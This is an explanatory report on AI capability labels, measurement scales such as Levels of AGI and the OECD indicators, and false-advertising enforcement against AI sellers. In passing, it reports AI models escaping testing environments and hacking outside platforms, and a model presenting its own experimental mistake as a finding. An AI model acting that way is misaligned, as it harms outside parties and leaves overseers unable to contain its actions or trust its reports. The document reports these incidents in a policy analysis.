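The Critical finding concerns one dangerous skill and uses a definition that OpenAI wrote well before the launch. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework contains that definition in nearly the same words. Brockman's statement was about general ability and did not rest on an agreed definition. A program that could only break into computers could be Critical without being close to AGI, while a system that matched the general ability of an educated adult who knows nothing about browser security could be AGI by some definitions but not Critical.

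OpenAI also had different incentives for the two labels. Calling Astra AGI brought publicity and, since April, no contractual disadvantage. Calling it Critical meant delays, restrictions and complaints from customers whose legitimate work the safeguards would sometimes interrupt. That makes the risk finding more credible, since OpenAI had less reason to invent it. "Too dangerous to release in full" is still a flattering way to describe a product, and OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests and judged the result. But a company that only wanted publicity could have got it without the delays and restrictions.

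### Has a marketing label moved a threshold?

There is no documented case of a company or government moving a risk threshold because somebody called a model AGI. The EU and California adopted their numerical thresholds before the Astra launch, and OpenAI judged Astra by a definition more than a year old.

The changes proposed or made since then have other recorded reasons, chiefly break-ins by AI models, which officials can identify without a definition of intelligence. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, after its models hacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state's review recommended mandatory safety standards, independent oversight and a power to order emergency shutdowns. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California,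 2026) cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing environments and attacked outside platforms, along with companies' efforts to have AI build new AI.

In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its safety policy by dropping a promise to hold back training if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards. The company cited slow government action, the difficulty of acting alone and the ambiguity of its own thresholds, but didn't mention any change in what people called its models.

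The absence of a documented case is only moderate evidence that labels don't move thresholds. Few officials would write that a label had persuaded them, and a label could make a legislature more eager to act without visibly affecting the threshold it sets. The Astra launch was also only three months ago, a short time in lawmaking.

Replacing a label with a meaningless one shows whether a rule depends on it. If Californian lawmakers replaced "frontier model" with "class A model", the law would cover exactly the same models, because it defines them by a training-compute threshold. OpenAI could likewise rename its "Critical" risk level "level 2" without changing its duties. The October 2025 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, however, depends on the word "AGI". Without that word or a definition to replace it, nobody could have said when Microsoft's exclusive rights ended.

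### Vague words inside thresholds

Thresholds based on tests still need ordinary words to describe what counts as passing. "Significant uplift", a common phrase in discussions of weapons risk, means that a model makes a dangerous task significantly easier than it would be with a search engine or textbook. Suppose that 2% of untrained volunteers complete a hazardous laboratory procedure with the internet alone and 6% complete it with a model's help. The model has tripled the success rate, or raised it by four percentage points. In a trial with 50 people in each group, the difference would be one success versus three, which could easily be chance. People could correctly describe the same result as alarming, small or statistically insignificant.

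"Expert" is also ambiguous. A threshold that requires a model to match an expert in virology could mean a recent doctoral graduate answering written questions or a laboratory head with 20 years of practical experience, and a model might match the graduate years before it matches the laboratory head.

Risk thresholds sometimes use the same labels as product launches. In the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, one sign of a Critical ability to improve AI is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", a phrase made of terms that companies routinely use loosely. Evaluators could disagree for years about whether an agent fits that description. The threshold can also be met if AI cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months running. This is much easier to check because it mostly requires measuring time and agreeing on what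 counts as a generation.

Vague terms tend to inflate claims in marketing, where a company gains from applying "AGI" too early, but they tend to deflate claims about risk thresholds. Crossing a threshold brings burdens, so a company gains from deciding that the uplift isn't yet "significant". OpenAI's decision on Astra went against that incentive. Anthropic has described a milder version of the problem, in which models came close to its thresholds and its staff couldn't establish whether the models had crossed them.

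California may soon have to deal with this in law. The November recommendations include a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", which the governor's office defines as a model designing its own successor without human input. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* uses the same term for the point when AI fully automates AI research and development. A model that designed its successor while people still ran the experiments could meet the governor's definition but not Carnegie's. A company could also have one engineer approve each design and argue that the model met neither definition.

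## Can a standard scale replace the labels?

People would argue less about words such as "expert" and "superhuman" if everyone measured AI on the same scale. Researchers have proposed several scales since 2023. All of them compare machines with people, but they differ in which people and abilities they include and how they combine the results. The same system can therefore count as AGI on one scale and fall far short of it on another.

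### Levels of AGI

In *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid called "Levels of AGI" to replace a single finish line with a series of stages. They cited the standard levels of driving automation as a precedent. The grid rates a system's performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and its generality, which is either narrow or general. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

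| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

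Levels 2 and above compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing is "Competent" only if it is at least as good as that of the median person who is fluent and literate in English. A general system receives the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics. They therefore rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI".

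That name brings back the confusion the grid was supposed to remove. A system that does most things about as well as an unskilled person gets a label with "AGI" in it, although Morris and colleagues think many existing definitions of AGI correspond to level 2, and the one in OpenAI's Charter to level 4. Even a specialist can misreport the result, as David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute does in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* when he writes that the grid puts current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and not at any level of genuine AGI.

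A separate autonomy scale describes how much a person hands over to the system. Its six levels run from 0, where a person does everything, through Tool, Consultant, Collaborator and Expert to Agent, a fully autonomous system. Keeping autonomy separate is sensible, because a hospital might use a very capable system only as a consultant. But "Expert" is also a level on the performance scale, where it means something different. Morris and colleagues thought the Agent level would probably require Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence, yet companies were selling "agents" within about two years.

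The grid also lacks a set of tasks and a pass mark, meaning the share of those tasks that a system must master to reach a level. Morris and colleagues define a level by performance on "most" tasks but expect the eventual pass mark to be a very high percentage. A system that matched the median skilled adult on 85 of 100 tasks would be Competent AGI if the pass mark were 80% but Emerging AGI if it were 90%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the grid for treating generality as all or nothing and propose five levels of generality, based on the breadth of tasks that a system has mastered.

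### Ten domains and one total

Hendrycks and colleagues took a more numerical approach in *A Definition of AGI*. Their scale has ten domains worth 10 points each, and 100 points means AGI. They started from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from a standard version of the theory and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones.

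| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain divides into narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, gives 4 points for working out a hidden pattern, 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people know, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 lost 2 points on patterns and 1 on adapting. Both models scored zero on memory storage because they could not retain information from earlier sessions, such as an address somebody had mentioned that morning.

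The scale has an advantage over looser definitions. As Aguilera Briones points out, psychologists had settled its structure before the argument about AGI began, so a developer can't quietly drop the domains where its model does badly. But Hendrycks and colleagues still had to choose the tests and the weights. They gave moving a mouse pointer quickly 1 point, the same as planning, and they acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

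*A Definition of AGI* describes tasks and gives examples instead of setting a fixed exam, and it lets anyone grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes the definition harder to train for, but two graders could publish different totals for the same model. In August 2026 its website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the best-known score on the scale is for a model that predates the advances of 2026.

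### What a total can hide

A plain average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Suppose that a clinic is choosing between two systems to follow patients over several months:

| System | Domain scores out of 100 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 in nine domains, 0 in memory storage | 90 | 0 |
| B | 70 in all ten domains | 70 | 70 |

System A has the higher mean but retains nothing about patients between visits, so the clinic should probably choose B. A would be better for answering isolated exam questions. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example, warning that a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total, but people who quote "57%" usually leave them out.

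Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to build the penalty for weak spots into the total. The method uses the generalized mean of n scores,

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

where p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p goes to minus infinity the result approaches the minimum. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5's ordinary mean, 58 in the version of the scores that Fourati used, becomes 24, and GPT-4's 27 becomes 7.

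These lower numbers depend on an arbitrary choice, though they look more cautious. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so the result should be zero. Fourati reports 16 because the calculation replaces the zero with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with 1 point out of 100 would give 39, even though a memory score of 1 is hardly better than a score of 0.

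Fourati also argues that 24 is realistic because GPT-5 versions scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 85% on the same puzzles, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). AI's balance across all ten domains is unlikely to have improved that much in eight months, so the earlier match was probably a coincidence.

The minimum has its own problems. A deaf mathematician would score close to zero on auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. Measurement error also pulls the minimum down. If a system's true score is 70 in all ten domains and each test has a typical error of 5 points, the lowest of the ten results will average about 62. Publishing all ten scores avoids both problems but doesn't provide a single headline number.

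### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. It wanted a tool that officials could use without interpreting test results. The indicators are nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best systems of November 2024 at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory. It rates them at level 2 for social interaction, problem solving, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), handling objects and robotic intelligence.

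The OECD explains that these ratings are middling partly because of how it built the scales. Its experts put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones, so the best current systems were bound to land near the middle. Readers could easily misread the ratings as meaning that AI was about halfway to human ability, but going from level 3 to level 5 could take two years or thirty.

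The ratings also draw on different systems. Creativity was rated level 3 because of AlphaZero, a program that found surprising strategies for board games, while language models were typically at level 2. Readers may imagine a single machine with all nine abilities, but nobody had built one.

According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them. The scales are based on formal tests where possible and expert judgement elsewhere, mainly for social interaction, creativity and the higher levels. They are not always consistent. The metacognition scale includes critical evaluation of an AI's own knowledge at level 3, but the language scale doesn't include critical thinking until level 5. The OECD also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness,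 but left it out of the release.

The OECD calls the indicators a beta version and asks researchers to challenge them. It suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. By that standard, a system would also need a capable robot body, a requirement that Morris, Hendrycks and their colleagues leave out.

### OpenAI's ladder and Google DeepMind's profiles

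OpenAI has used a much simpler scale internally. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its staff five levels: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as people do, agents that act for a user, "innovators" that help with inventions, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Most of these levels are kinds of product, and the reported descriptions include no test for whether an AI has reached any of them.

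Progress has not followed the ladder's order either. In 2026, OpenAI's systems were proving new mathematical theorems, which sounds like level 4, but GPT-6 Astra still failed about four in five freelance projects, which belong to level 3. A company could truthfully announce that it had reached "innovators", and listeners would wrongly assume that its agents were already dependable.

Google DeepMind has moved in the opposite direction, towards more detail. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. An evaluator would proceed in three steps:

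1. Test the AI system on private tasks for each faculty, with an independent group checking both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, and publish the ten percentages as a profile.

This is the most careful design of the group, but nobody has yet carried it out in full. The paper's profiles describe three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests leave large gaps in their coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many good tests are public, so models may have trained on the answers. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a $200,000 contest to design tests for those four faculties and for executive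 functions.

Both teams start from psychology, but their lists of ten still depend a lot on choices about what to count and how to group it. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed but don't count it as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Burnell and colleagues list social cognition separately, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread it across several domains.

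Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers increasingly sell models and tools as one product. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A memory test that allows internet searches measures searching instead of memory. Astra would therefore still have two scores on ARC-AGI-3, whichever scale an evaluator used.

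### Where GPT-6 Astra falls

Neither Google DeepMind nor the OECD has published a rating for GPT-6 Astra. Its public results allow a rough, unofficial placement on both of their scales.

On Levels of AGI, Astra is probably Virtuoso at mathematics, since it solved 97.6% of a set of research-level problems. But the overall rating depends on performance across most tasks. A Competent system, at the median of skilled adults, would be judged at least as good as a randomly chosen professional about half the time. Astra's work was judged at least as good as the professional's on about 21% of freelance projects. The projects included animation and audio, and the freelancers were probably better than average because clients had hired them. On this evidence, Astra is Emerging AGI overall, though an evaluator who chose mainly written questions could defend a rating of Competent.

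The estimates for Astra in the next table are also unofficial. A dash means that there is too little evidence or that the scale requires a robot.

| OECD scale | Best AI, November 2024 | GPT-6 Astra, estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | At least 3 | Weak analytical reasoning, the main doubt in 2024, is much less of a problem |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | Research-level mathematics |
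| Creativity | 3 | 3 | Found unknown software flaws and built attacks with them |
| Metacognition | 2 | 2 | Reported its own experimental mistake as a finding |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | No clear evidence of lasting learning on the job |
| Vision | 3 | – | |
| Social interaction | 2 | – | |
| Handling objects | 2 | – | |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | – | |

The same test results could therefore place Astra at "AGI, level 1" on Morris and colleagues' scale, which uses the term from the bottom level, and two or more levels short of AGI on the OECD's, which would reserve it for the top. Astra has no official total under *A Definition of AGI*, but full marks in nine domains would still leave it at 90 if it could not store new memories.

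### Which humans?

The choice of comparison group can greatly change a rating. Suppose that 1,000 adults, 50 of them lawyers, take a test of contract drafting. A system that beats all 950 non-lawyers and 10 of the lawyers has outperformed 96% of the adults, which would look excellent on a Google DeepMind profile. But among the skilled adults, in this case the lawyers, it is at the 20th percentile, well below Competent on Levels of AGI.

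| Scale | People used for comparison |
|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Adults with the relevant skill |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A "highly proficient", well-educated person |
| OECD indicators | Average people on some scales, experts on others |
| Google DeepMind's profiles | A representative sample of adults with secondary education |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their standard as a well-educated adult, but a score of 100% requires mastery of all ten domains. Many well-educated adults can't do calculus or tell which of two notes is higher, so they would score below 100%.

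Requiring a pass in every domain makes this worse. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would match at least half of their sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but few people are above the median in all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be (0.5¹⁰). People who do well in one ability tend to do well in others, so the real share is higher. If scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it would be one in 11. Even then, a machine that just passed would have met a standard that about nine in ten people would fail, so calling it "average" would understate its result.

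### Tests that stop telling models apart

Any scale needs tests that the best systems sometimes fail. Krakauer's paper tracks the highest scores on several well-known benchmarks and finds that they passed 90% at different times between 2020 and 2025. Near the ceiling, a stronger model can't score much higher than a weaker one, and small differences may come from faulty questions. For MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, the curve fitted to the top scores levels off at about 94%.

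The OECD hopes to keep its scales from going out of date by tying them to human abilities, which change slowly. The descriptions of each level may last, but the tests and ratings behind them won't. Its experts kept language models, including an early version of OpenAI's o1, at level 2 for problem solving because they judged them too brittle for a higher rating. The OECD had planned its first update for the beginning of 2026. A scale designed to correct hype can also make people too sceptical if its ratings are old. An official who used the November 2024 ratings today, for example, would badly underestimate AI in mathematics.

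Another option is to combine many tests and keep replacing the easy ones. Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind, with a margin of uncertainty. GPT-5 scores 150, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 (range 159.0 to 164.9) and Claude Fable 5 162.5. The published range shows that the last two scores are too close to determine which model is better. The index has no point marked "AGI", so no score counts as reaching it. An employer also can't tell from a score of 162 whether a model could do a particular job.

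### Is there one general ability to measure?

A single total makes most sense if one underlying ability drives performance on many tests. Psychologists have debated whether one does since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He called the common element g, for general intelligence. The first principal component is the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between people. In human data, it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation.

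*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* applies the same method to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. Krakauer collected results for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Among the 19 models with complete results on five of the benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variation, much more than it does in people.

Part of that figure reflects release dates. Developers improve everything from one generation to the next, so newer models do better on all the tests. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are closely related among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and know more words, which doesn't imply a common ability. Models also train on much of the same text, and companies work to raise their scores on the same benchmarks.

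Krakauer then divided the models into periods and repeated the analysis with four tests:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The percentages are less impressive than they look. If k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share is (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k. Four unrelated tests would give 25%, and four tests with a correlation of 0.9 would give about 92%.

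Krakauer interprets the drop to 64% as a sign that reasoning models have become more specialised, with some better at long chains of reasoning and others at recalling facts. But the last period has only four models, which the paper acknowledges are too few to confirm a second factor. Saturation could also produce the drop. Once every model scores about 95% on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise, so they correlate only weakly with differences on other tests.

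A larger analysis by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, covered 591 models and found that one factor explained about 66% of the variation in their scores. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor general achievement, because the tests mostly reward what a model has already learned. The evidence supports a common factor on written tests, at least as a statistical pattern. It doesn't show that a model with a high total can also interpret pictures or remember what happened last week, because the tests didn't cover those abilities.

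### Who uses the scales

Researchers have adopted the vocabulary faster than the measurements. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) reuses the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues. *Gubernaut* (2026) describes software that regulates the emotional tone of AI agents, using Google DeepMind's ten faculties. It counts two of them as "measured" and social cognition as "behaviorally evidenced", but states that it has no score against a human baseline. This use is fairly honest, but it shows how a developer could use the terms of a scientific scale without the comparison with people that gives them meaning.

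Governments have made some use of the OECD's work. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD has matched its nine scales to the demands of different occupations and added an "AI Capability Gap Index". This could help education and labour ministries plan. The EU and California, however, still base their thresholds for advanced models mainly on training compute.

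Forecasters have mostly written their own definitions. The expert panel LEAP defines AGI partly by comparison with the top tenth of experts, which resembles "Expert AGI" on the Google DeepMind grid. LEAP's definition adds the pass mark and price limit that Morris and colleagues left out. Morris and colleagues suggested that developers report each model's mixture of levels in its documentation, but OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave dozens of benchmark scores and no levels. There is no sign that major journals require authors to use any of the scales.

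Morris, the lead researcher behind Levels of AGI, now emphasises uneven abilities. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring how a model can reach expert level on hard tasks yet fail at ones most people find easy. If abilities stay extremely uneven, as Toner argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, no single level will describe a model well for some time.

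### Reporting tasks, reliability and cost

The alternative is to drop general labels and report what a system did, how often it succeeded and what it cost. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) uses this format for its puzzle competition. The winning entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle, solved or not. Untrained people could solve every puzzle. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $0.83 per solved puzzle, if checking the answers is free. A rival that solved 85% at $5 per puzzle would cost $5.88 per solved puzzle. Which is better depends on how much a failure costs the user, and the two can be compared without a label such as "human-level".

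Reliability needs a separate score because an average can hide where a model fails. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then confidently give a wrong answer to a very similar one. A user who can't predict such failures has to check every answer, even when the average score is high.

A report on Astra in this form would have listed its results on freelance projects, on Epoch AI's staff assignments and on ARC-AGI-3 in both harnesses, with the cost of each. It would have been much less exciting than "Welcome to the AGI era", but readers could have checked every part of it.

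The OECD has a strong objection to relying on tasks alone. A modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of tasks, and most combine several abilities that AI may acquire at different times. An education minister deciding what children should learn for 2040 can't read 10,000 results, and results for today's tasks are a poor guide to jobs that don't exist yet. A profile of nine or ten broad abilities is more useful for that decision, provided that it is dated and nobody adds up the scores.

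Buyers and safety officials usually face narrower questions. Burnell and colleagues, who designed the most detailed set of faculties, say that anyone deploying a system must still test it on the work it will do. A hospital manager considering an AI system for triage needs to know how often it misses emergencies among patients like the hospital's own, and how many staff hours it takes to catch its mistakes.

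## Can law make companies answer for false labels?

A hospital can test an AI system before paying for it, but most customers must rely on what the seller tells them. Laws against deceptive advertising give those customers some protection. American regulators have used these laws against the sellers of a "robot lawyer", an AI text detector and a "self-driving" car. Unlike "AGI", each of those labels promised a fairly definite result.

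### What counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main consumer protection agency in the United States, and Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. In a letter to Congress that courts still use as a guide, the FTC (1983) explained how it judges them. Applied to an advertisement, the method has three steps:

1. Work out what the whole advertisement would lead a reasonable customer to believe. A correction in small print doesn't help if customers will probably miss it.
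2. Check whether that belief is likely to be wrong.
3. Check whether the belief would affect the customer's decision. According to the law book *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*, the FTC presumes that explicit claims matter to customers, as do claims about a product's central characteristics. A company can try to prove otherwise.

A company must have adequate evidence for a factual claim when it makes the claim, so the FTC can act against a claim that nobody has proved false. The FTC also doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

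Sellers may still use vague praise, which lawyers call "puffery". Lumen Learning's business law textbook gives "greatest" and "best" as examples. In 2000 a federal appeals court considered the pizza chain Papa John's slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." According to She Writes' *The Best Piece on Puffery Ever Written*, the court held that the slogan, standing alone, was a "general statement of opinion" and not a fact on which customers would rely. The case arose under a different federal law but depended on the same distinction between praise and a checkable claim.

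### The "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In its complaint, the FTC said DoNotPay had advertised the chatbot as able to draft contracts and "ironclad" demand letters, prepare small-claims cases and challenge speeding tickets. The company's website also attributed a glowing quotation to the Los Angeles Times. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, noted that the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog the newspaper hosted.

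According to the FTC, DoNotPay never tested whether its "AI lawyer" worked at the level of a human lawyer, and it hired no lawyers to check the service's quality. The label had a fairly clear meaning, because customers know roughly what a lawyer does, and it described the main thing they were paying for. The FTC had to prove only that DoNotPay had no good evidence that its chatbot could do a lawyer's work, not that a chatbot could never do it.

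The commissioners approved the final order unanimously in January 2025. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence, so it could make the claim again if test results supported it. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Because the case was settled, no court has ruled on whether the phrase "robot lawyer" was deceptive.

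### Later FTC cases

A numerical claim is easier to check. Workado advertised its program for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the program to classify only academic writing, and that independent testing on general text found an accuracy of 53%. Suppose an editor uses the program on 1,000 articles, half of them written by AI. It would misclassify 20 articles at 98% accuracy but 470 at 53%, compared with about 500 for a coin toss.

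The FTC's final order requires Workado to have and keep reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for such evidence are still developing. An honest company may therefore not know how much testing is enough.

The case against Air AI involved a claim closer to the label "agent". According to the FTC (2025), Air AI advertised "conversational AI" that could replace human customer service representatives, and told buyers they would make a lot of money with it. The company settled in March 2026 and accepted a ban on marketing business opportunities. CFO Dive reports a judgment of $18 million, of which the operators will pay $50,000 because they can't afford the rest.

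Penalties the size of DoNotPay's $193,000 may not deter many sellers. Suppose a false label would bring a company $2 million in profit, with a 10% chance of getting caught. A $193,000 penalty would cost it $19,300 on average. The penalty would have to exceed $20 million for its average cost to exceed the profit, though bad publicity and a ban on future claims would also hurt the company.

The FTC has kept bringing these cases under both the Biden and Trump administrations. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, counted three new cases about AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which will pay $930,000 in total over false claims about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". All of these cases were about specific promises about a product, and none was about a broad label such as "AGI".

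### "AI washing"

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, has pursued companies for "AI washing", or making false claims about their use of AI. In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither firm admitted or denied the allegations, according to the law firm Kramer Levin.

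Delphia had said it used AI to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and offered "expert AI-driven forecasts". Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said the firms had told clients they were using AI in certain ways when they were not.

Investigators can check whether a firm uses AI as it claims by looking at its software and records. It is harder to decide whether a firm that does use AI has exaggerated what the AI can do. Global Predictions' advertising used the capability label "expert", but the SEC did not have to define the word to show that the firm had misdescribed its technology.

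Enforcement has since moved from settlements with companies to parallel civil and criminal charges against executives, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Donahue writes in a guest post on the legal blog The D&O Diary that the SEC still treated AI washing as a classic enforcement target in 2025 and planned to focus on AI in its 2026 inspections of firms.

### Why "AGI era" would be harder to challenge

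No regulator or court appears to have ruled on a claim to have built AGI. Greg Brockman's remarks at the GPT-6 Astra launch would make a difficult first case. He said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun, which is an opinion about a feeling. A regulator would have to show what customers thought he was promising, and they could have understood "AGI" in several incompatible ways. OpenAI could also answer that its launch post never called Astra AGI.

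The same word could be legally risky in a different advertisement. If a company sold "an AGI that can do any office job", the FTC could demand to see the company's tests on office jobs, because the rest of the phrase would define what "AGI" leaves undefined.

OpenAI's numbers are easier to examine than Brockman's remarks. A regulator could ask whether customers who saw the ARC-AGI-3 scores of Astra and Claude Opus 5 side by side would wrongly assume both models used the same harness. OpenAI would have a good defence, because both scores came from tests and a footnote disclosed OpenAI's own harness.

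The law can therefore encourage companies to be vague. A single independent test discredited Workado's "98 percent" claim, but a phrase like "a new generation of intelligence" is too vague to test. A company worried about lawsuits might publish fewer scores and more slogans, which would leave customers with less to check.

### The levels of driving automation

Cars are a test case for whether a standard vocabulary would help. SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels.

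| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or steps in briefly, as with emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and takes over whenever necessary |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | May stop watching, but must take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing, while those conditions last |
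| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

The levels describe how the person and the system divide the work, not how well the system drives. A car that needs correcting only once in 10,000 miles is still level 2 if its driver has to watch for that one mistake, while a slow shuttle that circles a campus unsupervised can be level 4. This makes the scale easier to apply than one that compares AI with human ability, because the manufacturer has to tell the driver when to pay attention.

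Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" were both level 2 systems on the SAE scale. The Center for Auto Safety (2019) pointed this out about Autopilot in a letter asking California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to act. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* notes that Tesla had sold "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, although the software did not let its cars drive themselves. The name suggests level 4 or 5 to an ordinary buyer. The SAE scale already existed in 2016, so a standard vocabulary did not by itself stop Tesla from choosing a misleading name.

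### What California decided

The DMV licenses car makers and dealers, so it had a way to enforce its view. It objected to Tesla's marketing from May 2021 onward, including a statement that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In June 2024, an administrative judge refused Tesla's request to dismiss the case, without deciding whether the DMV's claims were right, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024).

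California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced the decision on 16 December 2025, more than six years after the Center for Auto Safety's letter. The DMV agreed with an administrative law judge that both "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. The cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla ran the advertisements, and they still couldn't when the DMV announced its decision. The announcement doesn't mention SAE levels, but it makes much the same distinction between helping a driver and replacing one.

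The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of the word "autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" and avoided the dealer suspension in February 2026. The ruling described Tesla's names as part of "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026).

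Tesla has since asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the DMV's order, which the company calls "deeply flawed" (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). The finding could still change, although Tesla has already altered its marketing.

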